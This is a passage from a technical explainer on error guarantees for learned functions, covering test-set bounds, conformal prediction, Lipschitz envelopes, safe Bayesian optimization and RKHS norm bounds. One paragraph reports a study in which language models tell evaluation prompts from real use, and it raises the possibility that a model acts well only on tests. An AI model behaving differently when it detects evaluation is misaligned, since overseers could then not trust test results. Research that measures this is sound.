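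This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because Stone fixes the distribution and then lets the number of samples n grow, while the no-free-lunch theorem fixes n first and lets the distribution depend on it. A user with 10,000 examples from an unknown distribution is in the second situation, and can't tell from Stone's result whether 10,000 examples are enough.

No rate of convergence can be guaranteed either, however slow. *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) shows that for any classification method and any sequence aₙ that tends to zero, there is a distribution for which the method's error rate is more than aₙ above the best possible rate for infinitely many sample sizes n. One such sequence, 1/ln(ln n), is still about 0.30 when n is a trillion. Unlike the bad task in the no-free-lunch theorem, Devroye's distribution stays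 the same as n grows.

A long tail of rare inputs is enough to make learning this slow. The probability can be spread over an infinite list of inputs, with the later ones so rare and so numerous that after n samples the unseen inputs still have a total probability well above aₙ. If every input is labeled by a coin flip, the method can do no better than chance on the unseen ones, so about half of their probability counts as error. For some fixed outcome of the coin flips, this remains roughly true at infinitely many sample sizes.

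Faster convergence is possible when the class is restricted. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves that every class of two-valued functions has one of four optimal rates, measured by how far the error rate exceeds that of the class's best member. For a finite class, the excess falls exponentially in n. For an infinite class, it falls almost exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the class's structure. These rates contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so they describe how a learning curve eventually behaves but can't be used to bound the error after a given number of examples.

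### Testing on fresh cases

Measuring the error afterwards is much easier. Suppose the learned function f̂ is final, and someone draws n new cases independently from the distribution in which f̂ will be used, records the correct answers, and counts the mistakes. Then f̂ gets each case wrong independently with the same unknown probability r, no matter how complicated the ground truth is or how the learner found f̂.

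By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed error rate differs from r by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% with n = 10,000 gives t ≈ 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the observed one. If there are no failures, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. A function with failure rate r passes all n cases with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. Passing all 10,000 cases therefore supports a failure rate of at most about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. To support a rate of at most one in a million, the tester would need about three million cases without a failure.

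None of this conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, because a test only measures a method's error rate. If the method is poorly suited to the task, the measured rate will be near 50%, and that measurement is just as valid as a low one.

The calculation requires that f̂ doesn't depend on the test cases. A developer who tests 1,000 models on the same cases and keeps the best one may choose a model that scored well by luck. If the models were all fixed in advance, dividing the 5% among them makes the bound valid again, and the margin for 10,000 cases grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. This correction doesn't work if the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to its test results, because the later models depend on the cases.

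A guarantee of low average error also requires a limit on the size of each error. When outputs are numbers, the average error can be huge even if f̂ does well on every test case. Suppose that f̂ is exact except on one input in a million, where it is off by a billion. Its average error is 1,000, but 10,000 test cases have a 99% chance of including no such input. If errors can be arbitrarily large, no test can bound their average without further assumptions, but a test can bound how often the error exceeds a chosen size.

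### Intervals with average coverage

Conformal prediction builds on the last point. It works with any learned function and gives each prediction an interval that contains the recorded output with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes several versions, of which the split method is the simplest.

Suppose the target coverage is 90% and 99 calibration cases remain after f̂ is trained. The size of the error on each case is |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)|. Let q be the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. The interval for a new input x runs from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

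The proof uses the rank of the new case's error. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90% (ties can only raise this probability), which puts the recorded output inside the interval. The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

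The general rule takes the k-th smallest of n errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the allowed failure probability. With 10 calibration cases and a target of 95%, k is 11. There is no eleventh error, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 cases.

The coverage is averaged over possible calibration sets and over inputs. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the coverage that a given set delivers typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and a larger set reduces this variation. More calibration data do not remove the averaging over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. If one patient in 20 is under 25, the doctor's ranges can be right for 95% of patients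 overall by being right for everyone aged 25 or over and wrong for everyone younger.

A patient would want 95% coverage for people with exactly their own characteristics. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs vary continuously. To see why, suppose a method has 95% coverage at every input under every distribution. Choose an input x, any number y, and a neighbourhood of x so small that the training inputs almost certainly all miss it. Then change the distribution so that every output in the neighbourhood equals y. The method's intervals there must now contain y with probability 95%. But the training data almost always come from outside the neighbourhood, where nothing has changed, so the intervals must contain y almost as often under the original distribution. Since y was arbitrary, every number has about a 95%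 chance of being in the interval, and the interval's expected length is infinite.

The result doesn't apply to an input that has positive probability, such as one of five machine settings. Enough cases will accumulate at each setting for the technician to calibrate it separately.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals that fail for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. These intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The requirement covers every possible group, including groups of patients who have nothing in common except that the method fails for them.

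Useful intervals become possible again if coverage needs to hold only for certain groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues show that the achievable width then depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups. This restriction is a choice about whom to protect, so it cannot be false as an assumption about f can. Later papers, including *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), study other targets between average coverage and coverage at every input. Methods that aim for coverage at every input usually assume that the output distribution varies smoothly with the input, and even then they achieve it only as the number of samples tends to infinity.

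### Rare regions and changed inputs

A small failure rate can still mean many failures. Suppose f̂ fails on inputs with a total probability of one in 100,000. A test of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none of these inputs, but a service that answers ten million requests a day will fail about 100 times a day. Where a single failure is unacceptable, as for the reactor controller, the operator needs a pointwise guarantee. The proof about conformal intervals shows that data cannot supply one without an assumption about how outputs vary.

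The inputs may also change after the test. If no set of inputs becomes more than ten times as likely as it was during the test, the failure rate grows at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. But the factor of ten is still an assumption, about the inputs rather than f. If the new inputs come from a region the test didn't cover, no such factor exists, and f̂ could fail on all of them.

Restricting the function class can restore a guarantee here if the learned function may decline to answer. Suppose the highest current that a fuse survived in the trials was 9.8 amperes and the lowest that blew one was 10.2. Every threshold consistent with the data gives the same predictions below 9.8 and above 10.2, so those predictions are correct however the currents are chosen. The engineer abstains between the two values. With probability at least 95%, 369 trials leave a gap that contains at most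 2% of currents drawn as in the trials.

That simple rule fails for many other classes. If the class consists of intervals and every training label is 0, a tiny interval around any unseen input could still fit the data, so a rule that waits for all consistent functions to agree would abstain almost everywhere. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. The method also receives the unlabeled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. It looks for functions that fit the training data but disagree with its own answers on many of the test inputs, and it abstains where they disagree. Its guarantee still depends on the function class. If the class contains the ground truth, the method probably gives few wrong answers on the test inputs and rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution. It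 may abstain on nearly all of the test inputs if they are unlike the training inputs.

The inputs used to test language models can differ from those the models meet in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the answers by the probability of ranking a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92. Nobody could do better than chance if the two kinds of input came from the same distribution. A model that recognises tests could in principle behave well on them and badly elsewhere, and passing 10,000 test cases without a failure would then bound its failure rate only on inputs that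 look like tests. The study did not establish that recognising tests changed how the models behaved.

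## How does a known Lipschitz constant give a bound?

The simplest restriction that bounds the error at every input is a limit on how steeply the ground truth can change. Suppose an engineer knows that the Lipschitz constant of f is at most L. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. In the example of the five zeros, the unseen input 0.6 is 0.1 away from the sample at 0.5. With L = 50, f(0.6) must therefore lie between −5 and 5, which rules out the polynomial that reached 1,000 there.

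### Upper and lower envelopes

With exact data, each sample (xᵢ, yᵢ) limits f at every other input. At x, the function can be at most L·d(x, xᵢ) above yᵢ and at most the same amount below it. On a graph, these limits form a cone above the sample and another below it, and f must pass between them. Since f must respect the limits from all the samples at once, only the tightest ones matter:

- upper envelope: U(x) = the smallest of yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) over all samples
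- lower envelope: V(x) = the largest of yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ) over all samples

The ground truth satisfies V(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) everywhere. Suppose that the data are f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1. The possible values at three unseen inputs are:

| Input | Range if L = 2 | Range if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | −4 to 6 |
| 3 | −3 to 5 | −19 to 21 |

With these data, each range is five times as wide for L = 10 as for L = 2. The ranges also widen with distance from the samples, and outside the sampled interval they grow without limit.

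Other data can give much narrower ranges. If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and L = 2, the function has to increase at the maximum rate from 0 to 1, so the two samples determine it on that interval.

### Why the envelopes cannot be tightened

The upper envelope is itself a consistent function, which takes two steps to prove.

1. U passes through the data. At a sampled input xⱼ, the cone from sample j has the value yⱼ. No other cone is lower there, because the data come from a function with constant at most L, so yⱼ ≤ yᵢ + L·d(xⱼ, xᵢ) for every i.
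2. U has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Let i be the sample whose cone is lowest at x. At another input x′, U(x′) ≤ yᵢ + L·d(x′, xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) + L·d(x, x′) = U(x) + L·d(x, x′). Exchanging x and x′ gives the same limit in the other direction.

The same proof works for V with the signs reversed. U(x) and V(x) are therefore the largest and smallest values that any consistent function takes at x, and no method can guarantee a tighter range. Weighted averages of U and V also fit the data and satisfy the Lipschitz bound L, so every value between V(x) and U(x) is possible.

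This construction proves McShane's extension theorem. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) states it for any metric space, meaning any set with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. According to the paper, the theorem can fail for functions with several outputs. An engineer can still bound each output separately, but some combinations of values within those bounds may be impossible.

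Knowing that f has no corners would not tighten the bounds. Milanese and Novara assume that f has a continuous gradient whose length never exceeds L. They show that such functions can come arbitrarily close to the envelopes, even though the envelopes have corners and so are excluded, which means the bounds are still the best possible. A tighter bound would need a further numerical limit, such as one on how fast the slope changes.

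### The midpoint and its error

The best single prediction at x is the midpoint of the possible values, as for any function class. Here that midpoint is (U(x) + V(x))/2. If the nearest sample has output y and is a distance r away, then U(x) is at most y + L·r and V(x) is at least y − L·r. The midpoint's error is at most half the gap between the envelopes, so it is at most L·r.

The fill distance h is the largest distance from any input in the domain to its nearest sample, so the midpoint prediction's error is at most L·h everywhere. For samples at 0 and 1 on the interval between them, h is 0.5, and with L = 2 the error is at most 1. When both outputs are 1, the error at 0.5 can reach 1. Halving h halves the bound, but it can take many more samples when inputs have several coordinates.

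Choosing another consistent function can double the error. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) uses the lower envelope as an approximation and proves that its error is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest sample. In the example with L = 2, the lower envelope is 0 at 0.5, where f could be 2.

A simpler method predicts the output of the nearest sample. Its error is also at most L·r, but because it ignores the other samples, it can have a larger error than necessary. If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and L = 2, then f(0.49) must be 0.98. The midpoint method predicts this value, while the nearest-sample method predicts 0. Milanese and Novara point out that methods with the smallest possible error on the least favourable data can do arbitrarily worse than necessary on the data actually recorded. They prove that the midpoint has the smallest guaranteed error for the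 recorded data, whether one measures the largest error over the domain or an average.

### Noise and rougher functions

If the noise has magnitude at most δ̄, the upper cone from each sample starts at yᵢ + δ̄ and the lower one at yᵢ − δ̄. With δ̄ = 0.1 and L = 2, the range at 0.5 in the first example widens from [0, 2] to [−0.1, 2.1]. The midpoint's error is now at most L·h + δ̄.

Nearby samples can reduce the uncertainty caused by noise. Suppose an instrument records 1.00 at an input of 0 and 0.85 at 0.01, again with δ̄ = 0.1 and L = 2. The first record puts f(0) between 0.90 and 1.10. The second implies that f(0) is at most 0.85 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.97, so f(0) must lie between 0.90 and 0.97. Milanese and Novara illustrate their method with ten noisy measurements of a sine curve, and at five of them this effect moves the midpoint of the range away from the recorded value.

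Input measurements can also contain errors. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, show that if each recorded input is off by at most ε, adding L·ε to the noise bound keeps the envelopes valid. They also prove that extra data can only tighten the envelopes, so dropping samples to save computing time leaves the bound valid but looser.

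The square root of x has no finite Lipschitz constant because it becomes infinitely steep as x approaches zero. It does satisfy a Hölder condition, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)^α, with L = 1 and α = ½. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) uses such conditions with α between 0 and 1. Since d^α also obeys the triangle inequality, the envelopes remain valid when it replaces d in every formula. With exact data, the midpoint's error is then at most L·h^α, so for α = ½, halving this bound requires reducing the fill distance h to a quarter.

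### When data refute L

All these bounds depend on the assumed L, and data can show that L is too small. In the example where f(0) = f(1) = 1, suppose a third exact measurement gives f(0.5) = 2.5. The function then rises by 1.5 over a distance of 0.5, an average slope of 3, so no function with L = 2 fits the data.

With noise, whether the data rule out a value of L depends on δ̄. If δ̄ is 0.25, the true values at 0, 0.5 and 1 could be 1.25, 2.25 and 1.25, so L = 2 is possible again. In general, a function consistent with the samples, L and δ̄ exists exactly when |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L·d(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 2δ̄ for every pair of samples. Milanese and Novara use an equivalent test to compute the smallest L consistent with the data for each noise bound. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) instead starts from an estimate of L, finds the smallest noise bound that fits, and multiplies that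 bound by a factor slightly above 1 for safety.

A value of L can pass the test and still be too small. For example, the original two measurements, f(0) = f(1) = 1, are compatible with L = 0, which would make f constant. Estimating L from observed slopes therefore requires further assumptions.

### The error of any learned function

Most users want a bound for a function they have already trained, such as a neural network, rather than for the midpoint. Let L̂ be the Lipschitz constant of the learned function f̂. For any sample xᵢ, one can split the error at x into three parts:

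|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)| + |f̂(xᵢ) − f̂(x)|.

The first part is at most L·d(x, xᵢ) and the last at most L̂·d(x, xᵢ), so

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)| + (L + L̂)·d(x, xᵢ).

If L = 2 and L̂ = 3, and f̂ is off by 0.05 at a sample 0.1 away from x, then its error at x is at most 0.05 + (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.55. With noisy data, the error at the sample is uncertain but at most |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)| + δ̄. *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) derives a related bound on a trained model's expected error that uses the fill distance instead of the distance to a particular sample.

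The user can in principle calculate L̂, or build the network so that L̂ is small, but L is an assumption about the ground truth, and L̂ cannot replace it. For example, if f(0) = f(1) = 1, the constant function f̂ = 1 fits both points perfectly and has L̂ = 0. Its error at 0.5 can still be as large as 5 if L is 10, and has no upper bound if L is unknown.

A user who can evaluate f̂ at x doesn't need L̂. Since f(x) lies between V(x) and U(x), the error is at most the distance from f̂(x) to the farther of the two. This bound is never looser than the one with two constants, but the two-constant bound is useful for covering a whole region without evaluating f̂ at every input in it.

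*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) argues that L̂ converges to L as the training set grows, provided that the model fits every training point exactly. The proof leaves a remainder of (L + L̂) times the distances from two inputs to their nearest training points. This remainder vanishes as the training inputs fill the space, but its size for any given number of samples depends on the unknown L, so L̂ can't stand in for L in a bound at that sample size.

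Adding the constants can give a needlessly loose bound when f̂ follows the slope of f closely. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) instead uses the Lipschitz constant of the error f − f̂. Suppose f̂ is a straight line with slope 50 and the slope of f always stays within 1 of that. At a distance of 0.1 from a sample that f̂ fits exactly, the sum of the constants gives an error bound of 10.1, while the constant of the error gives 0.1. Milanese and Novara likewise fit a rough model, then apply the envelopes to the residual. Both approaches still assume a limit on how far the slope of f can depart from the model's.

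### Interpolation and system identification

Several fields developed these envelopes separately. Beliakov's *Interpolation of Lipschitz functions* (2005) uses the midpoint to interpolate scattered data with several input coordinates, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing it.

In set-membership identification, the unknown function takes a machine's recent history as input and describes how the machine evolves. For the water heater, Milanese and Novara predict the next temperature from the two latest temperatures and the voltages applied 9 and 12 seconds before the latest temperature reading. They assume only limits on the gradient and the noise, rather than a formula such as a polynomial, and keep every function that fits the measurements within those limits.

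The heater's inputs mix degrees and volts, so measuring the distance between them requires deciding how many volts count as the same distance as one degree. Milanese and Novara rescale each coordinate according to how steeply a rough preliminary model responds to it. The choice of scale is part of the assumption about f. As *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) notes, two inputs at zero distance must have the same output, so giving the voltages no weight would mean assuming that they don't affect the temperature.

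Calliess combines these methods in what he calls kinky inference, which can also use known limits on the output, such as the fact that a density is never negative. He argues that the arithmetic is simple enough for a small embedded processor. He also built a controller for a simulated F-4 fighter using a version that estimates L from the data, and it outperformed controllers based on Gaussian processes (a statistical model of unknown functions) and neural networks.

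### Choosing which inputs to try

An engineer looking for the largest value of f can use the upper envelope U to skip inputs where f must be lower than the best value found so far. In *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) evaluate an input x only if U(x) is at least as large as that best value. If L = 2, f(0) = 1, and the best value so far is 1.6, the engineer can skip every input less than 0.3 from zero.

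The lower envelope matters when a bad trial could do damage. Suppose an engineer is tuning a robot's controller, and its performance must never fall below a limit T. After a trial at xₜ with measured performance y, the true performance there is at least y − δ̄, and it can fall by at most L per unit of distance. The engineer may therefore try any x for which

y − δ̄ − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ T.

If y = 5, δ̄ = 0.2, T = 2 and L = 4, every setting within (5 − 0.2 − 2)/4 = 0.7 of xₜ is safe. With L = 8, the radius is only 0.35. Each trial adds a new region of safe settings, and if the first setting is safe, every later one is too, by induction. But the search can get stuck, because with a single parameter to tune, it can never cross a range of unsafe values to reach a better setting on the other side.

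In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) show that the cone's starting height matters as well as its slope. They tested SafeOpt, a popular algorithm that starts the cone at a lower confidence limit from a statistical model rather than at y − δ̄. They set L 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid and used a common shortcut to set the width of the confidence limits. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. Since L was large enough, the likely cause is that the lower confidence limits were too high.

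Their alternative, LoSBO, uses y − δ̄ to determine which inputs are safe, and uses the statistical model only to choose among those inputs. A poor model can therefore slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well. They suspect that it can explore poorly in unusual cases, though they saw no such cases in their experiments.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the rule to several safety limits, each with its own Lipschitz constant and noise bound, and requires an input to satisfy every limit. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) keeps a second, optimistic set of states that might still prove safe, which helps a robot judge where further exploration is worthwhile.

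L has to come from outside the search. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating it by experiment in this setting, because even the trials used to estimate it would have to be safe.

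## How does a norm bound in a reproducing-kernel Hilbert space give a bound?

A norm bound in a reproducing-kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) limits the function's norm, a number that is computed from the whole function and grows as the function varies more sharply. A Lipschitz constant measures only how steep the function is at its steepest. With exact data, the norm bound gives an interval for f(x) through a short formula that follows from the geometry of ordinary vectors.

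### Functions as vectors

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Most examples here use k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|), which is 1 when the inputs coincide and 0.368 when they are 1 apart. If we fix one input at z, the kernel becomes a function of the other input, written k(·, z). For this kernel, that function is a peak of height 1 centred at z.

Weighted sums of peaks, f = α₁k(·, z₁) + … + αₘk(·, zₘ), behave like vectors, since one can add them and multiply them by numbers. The RKHS consists of all these sums and their limits. To measure lengths and angles it needs an inner product. For two peaks the definition is

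⟨k(·, z), k(·, z′)⟩ = k(z, z′),

and it extends to sums in the same way as for ordinary vectors. The inner product of f with the peak at x is then α₁k(x, z₁) + … + αₘk(x, zₘ), which is just f(x). This is the reproducing property:

⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x).

The RKHS norm is the length of f as a vector, so ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩, which equals the sum of αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs (i, j). The kernel must be positive definite, meaning that this sum is positive whenever the centres are distinct and the weights are not all zero.

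An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x). With the example kernel, a function of norm at most 2 therefore stays between −2 and 2 everywhere, before anyone collects data.

For this kernel, ‖f‖² also equals half the integral of f² + (f′)² over the whole line. Steep stretches raise the norm, but a very short one may raise it only a little. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the norm therefore doesn't limit the slope at any single point.

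### The minimum-norm interpolant

Suppose the outputs are exact. A weighted sum of peaks, one at each sampled input, is a function s = α₁k(·, x₁) + … + αₙk(·, xₙ). Requiring s(xᵢ) = yᵢ gives n linear equations for the n weights. These equations have exactly one solution because the kernel is positive definite.

For f(0) = f(1) = 1, the equations are α₁ + 0.368α₂ = 1 and 0.368α₁ + α₂ = 1, so both weights are 0.731. Each peak has the value 0.607 at 0.5, so s(0.5) = 0.731 × 2 × 0.607 = 0.887. The squared norm of s is the sum of αᵢyᵢ, which is 1.462, so ‖s‖ = 1.209.

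Every other function f in the space that passes through the data has a larger norm. The difference h = f − s is zero at each sampled input. By the reproducing property, h is therefore at right angles to every peak used in s, and so to s itself. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖h‖².

This makes s the minimum-norm interpolant. An assumed upper bound Γ on the norm of the ground truth is therefore inconsistent with the data if it is below ‖s‖, which is 1.209 here.

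The RKHS norm of s is larger when the outputs change more sharply between inputs. If the output were 1 at input 0 and −1 at input 1, ‖s‖ would be 1.78. Moving the second input to 0.1 would raise ‖s‖ to 4.58.

### A function that vanishes on the data

The proof that finite data give no bound used a function u that is zero at every sampled input but not at x. Every RKHS with a positive definite kernel contains one. Start from the peak at x and subtract a weighted sum of the peaks at the samples:

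g = k(·, x) − w₁k(·, x₁) − … − wₙk(·, xₙ),

with the weights chosen to make g zero at every sampled input. The value of g at x defines the power function P, through g(x) = P(x)². Since g is at right angles to every peak it subtracts, ‖g‖² = ⟨g, k(·, x)⟩ = g(x), so the norm of g is P(x).

Geometrically, P(x) is the distance from the peak at x to the nearest combination of the peaks at the samples. It is zero at a sampled input and positive elsewhere. It depends on where the samples are but not on the recorded outputs. In the example with samples at 0 and 1, both weights for x = 0.5 are 0.443. This gives P(0.5)² = 1 − 2 × 0.443 × 0.607 = 0.462, so P(0.5) = 0.680.

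For any number c, the function s + c·g passes through the data and has the value s(x) + c·P(x)² at x. Since c can be any number, knowing only that f is in the RKHS gives no bound on f(x). But a large |c| makes the norm large, because ‖s + c·g‖² = ‖s‖² + c²P(x)². If the norm is at most Γ, then |c| is at most √(Γ² − ‖s‖²)/P(x), and the value at x differs from s(x) by at most P(x)·√(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

No other consistent function departs further. For any consistent f, the difference h = f − s is at right angles to the peaks that g subtracts, so h(x) = ⟨h, k(·, x)⟩ = ⟨h, g⟩. This is at most ‖h‖·P(x) in size, and Pythagoras' theorem limits ‖h‖ to √(Γ² − ‖s‖²). Therefore

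|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(Γ² − ‖s‖²),

and the bound cannot be tightened. It also makes s(x) the midpoint of the possible values at every x, whatever Γ is. An engineer can therefore compute the best estimate without knowing Γ, but not its error.

Maddalena and colleagues say this bound is known but not widely disseminated. The more common version, Γ·P(x), does not use the recorded outputs. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying result to a 1959 paper by Weinberger and Golomb.

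The product Γ·P(x) is M(x) from optimal recovery, the error when every recorded output is zero. For recorded inputs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, P(0.6) is 0.346. A function in this space that is zero at those five inputs and equals 1,000 at 0.6 must therefore have a norm of at least about 2,890.

### The bound with two samples

For f(0) = f(1) = 1, the formula gives these ranges:

| Input | s(x) | P(x) | Range if Γ = 2 | Range if Γ = 10 |
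|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.959 | 0.418 | 0.29 to 1.63 | −3.19 to 5.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.680 | −0.20 to 1.97 | −5.86 to 7.63 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.991 | −1.44 to 1.71 | −9.70 to 9.97 |

At 0.5, the half-width is 1.08 for Γ = 2 and 6.75 for Γ = 10. The ranges level off far from the samples because a norm of at most Γ keeps f between −Γ and Γ, whereas the Lipschitz ranges grow without limit.

The difference Γ² − ‖s‖² limits how far the function can depart from s. A third exact sample at x with output y raises ‖s‖² by ((y − s(x))/P(x))². At x = 0.5, the predicted output of 0.887 would leave ‖s‖ at 1.209, while an output of 1.5 would raise it to 1.509, leaving less room for departures elsewhere. Maddalena and colleagues prove that an extra exact sample never widens the range of possible values at any input.

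### Noisy outputs

If each output may be wrong by up to δ̄, the true values at the sampled inputs are also unknown. Every set of candidate values within δ̄ of the records has its own interpolant and its own range at x, and the upper bound is the highest value in any of these ranges. Scharnhorst and colleagues turn this search into a problem with n + 1 unknowns: the true values c₁, …, cₙ at the samples and the value cₓ at x. The task is to make cₓ as large as possible under two conditions:

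- |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ δ̄ for every sample
- the minimum-norm interpolant through all n + 1 points has a norm of at most Γ

Minimizing cₓ gives the lower bound. It is enough to consider the function's values at the n + 1 inputs, because any function in the space splits into a combination of the kernel functions centred at those inputs and a remainder orthogonal to them. The remainder adds to the norm without changing any of the values. The problem is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one.

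In the two-sample example with Γ = 2 and δ̄ = 0.1, the range at 0.5 becomes −0.34 to 1.99. Noise lowers the bottom of the range by 0.15 but raises the top by only 0.02, because if both true values were 1.1, the interpolant would be higher at 0.5 but would also use more of the budget.

At a sampled input, the range is never wider than 2δ̄. Repeated measurements can narrow it further. If two readings at the same input differ by the full 2δ̄, the true value must be halfway between them.

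A user has to solve two such problems for every input of interest, and each involves inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples. For the problem as stated above, the bound is valid only if the solver reaches the exact optimum, which Lahr and colleagues raise as an objection. Scharnhorst and colleagues also derive an equivalent dual problem that avoids the inverse. Any trial solution of the dual gives a valid, if looser, bound, so the user can stop the solver early.

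They also give a closed-form bound around any chosen kernel model, which needs no optimisation at each input. It adds the largest effect noise can have on the interpolant's value to the largest effect noise can have on the norm. These two effects may come from different sets of errors, so this bound is looser.

### The Hénon experiment

Scharnhorst and colleagues tested both bounds on one component of the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos, with a sine wave added:

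f(z₁, z₂) = 1 − 0.8z₁² + z₂ + 8·sin(0.8z₂).

Both inputs run from −10 to 10, and the values from about −97 to 19. The kernel was the squared-exponential, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), whose lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Here ℓ was 5, and Γ was estimated from data as 1,200.

With 100 samples and noise of at most 1, the optimal upper bound was on average 3.01 above the true function when the samples formed a regular grid, and 8.02 above it when they were random. Raising the noise bound to 5 increased these distances to 9.57 and 18.97. Random samples gave especially poor bounds near the edges of the domain.

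The team also compared the two methods along the line z₁ = −3, with the noise bound at 1:

| Samples | Average width, optimal bounds | Average width, closed-form bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8.93 | 21.13 |
| Random | 18.96 | 34.62 |

Wide bounds lead to overly cautious decisions. A second test minimised a known objective while keeping f at or below −10, using the upper bound in place of the unknown f. The true minimum was 5.69. The minimum found using the bound was 7.67 with 100 grid samples and 10.96 with 100 random samples.

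The third test used a simulated chemical reactor to check whether a planned sequence of control actions would keep two concentrations within their limits. At each step, the bounds define a box that must contain the reactor's state. The optimal boxes had an average area of 0.0741, compared with 0.1780 for the closed-form boxes. For one starting state, only the optimal bounds proved the plan safe.

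### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

Many users of kernels work with Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function as random. The kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, and conditioning on the data gives a posterior mean μ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x) at every input. Write K for the table of kernel values between the samples and k(x) for the list of kernel values between x and each sample. Then

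μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x),

where λ is the assumed noise variance. As λ goes to zero, μ becomes the minimum-norm interpolant s and σ becomes the power function P.

These formulas also give guarantees for a fixed f when only the noise is random. The guarantees have the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x),

and they hold at every input and after every sample with probability at least 1 − p. Fiedler and colleagues review the possible choices of β. Srinivas and colleagues gave the first in 2010, for bounded noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2017 version, with smaller constants, also covers sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation R. A tighter one follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

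β = Γ + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2·ln(1/p)).

In each of the last two, β is the norm of f (or its upper bound Γ) plus a term for the noise, so assuming that the noise is random doesn't remove the need for a norm bound.

In the two-sample example with Γ = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and p = 5%, β is 5.88 and the interval at 0.5 is 0.88 ± 4.02. This interval is useless because the norm bound alone already puts f(0.5) between −2 and 2.

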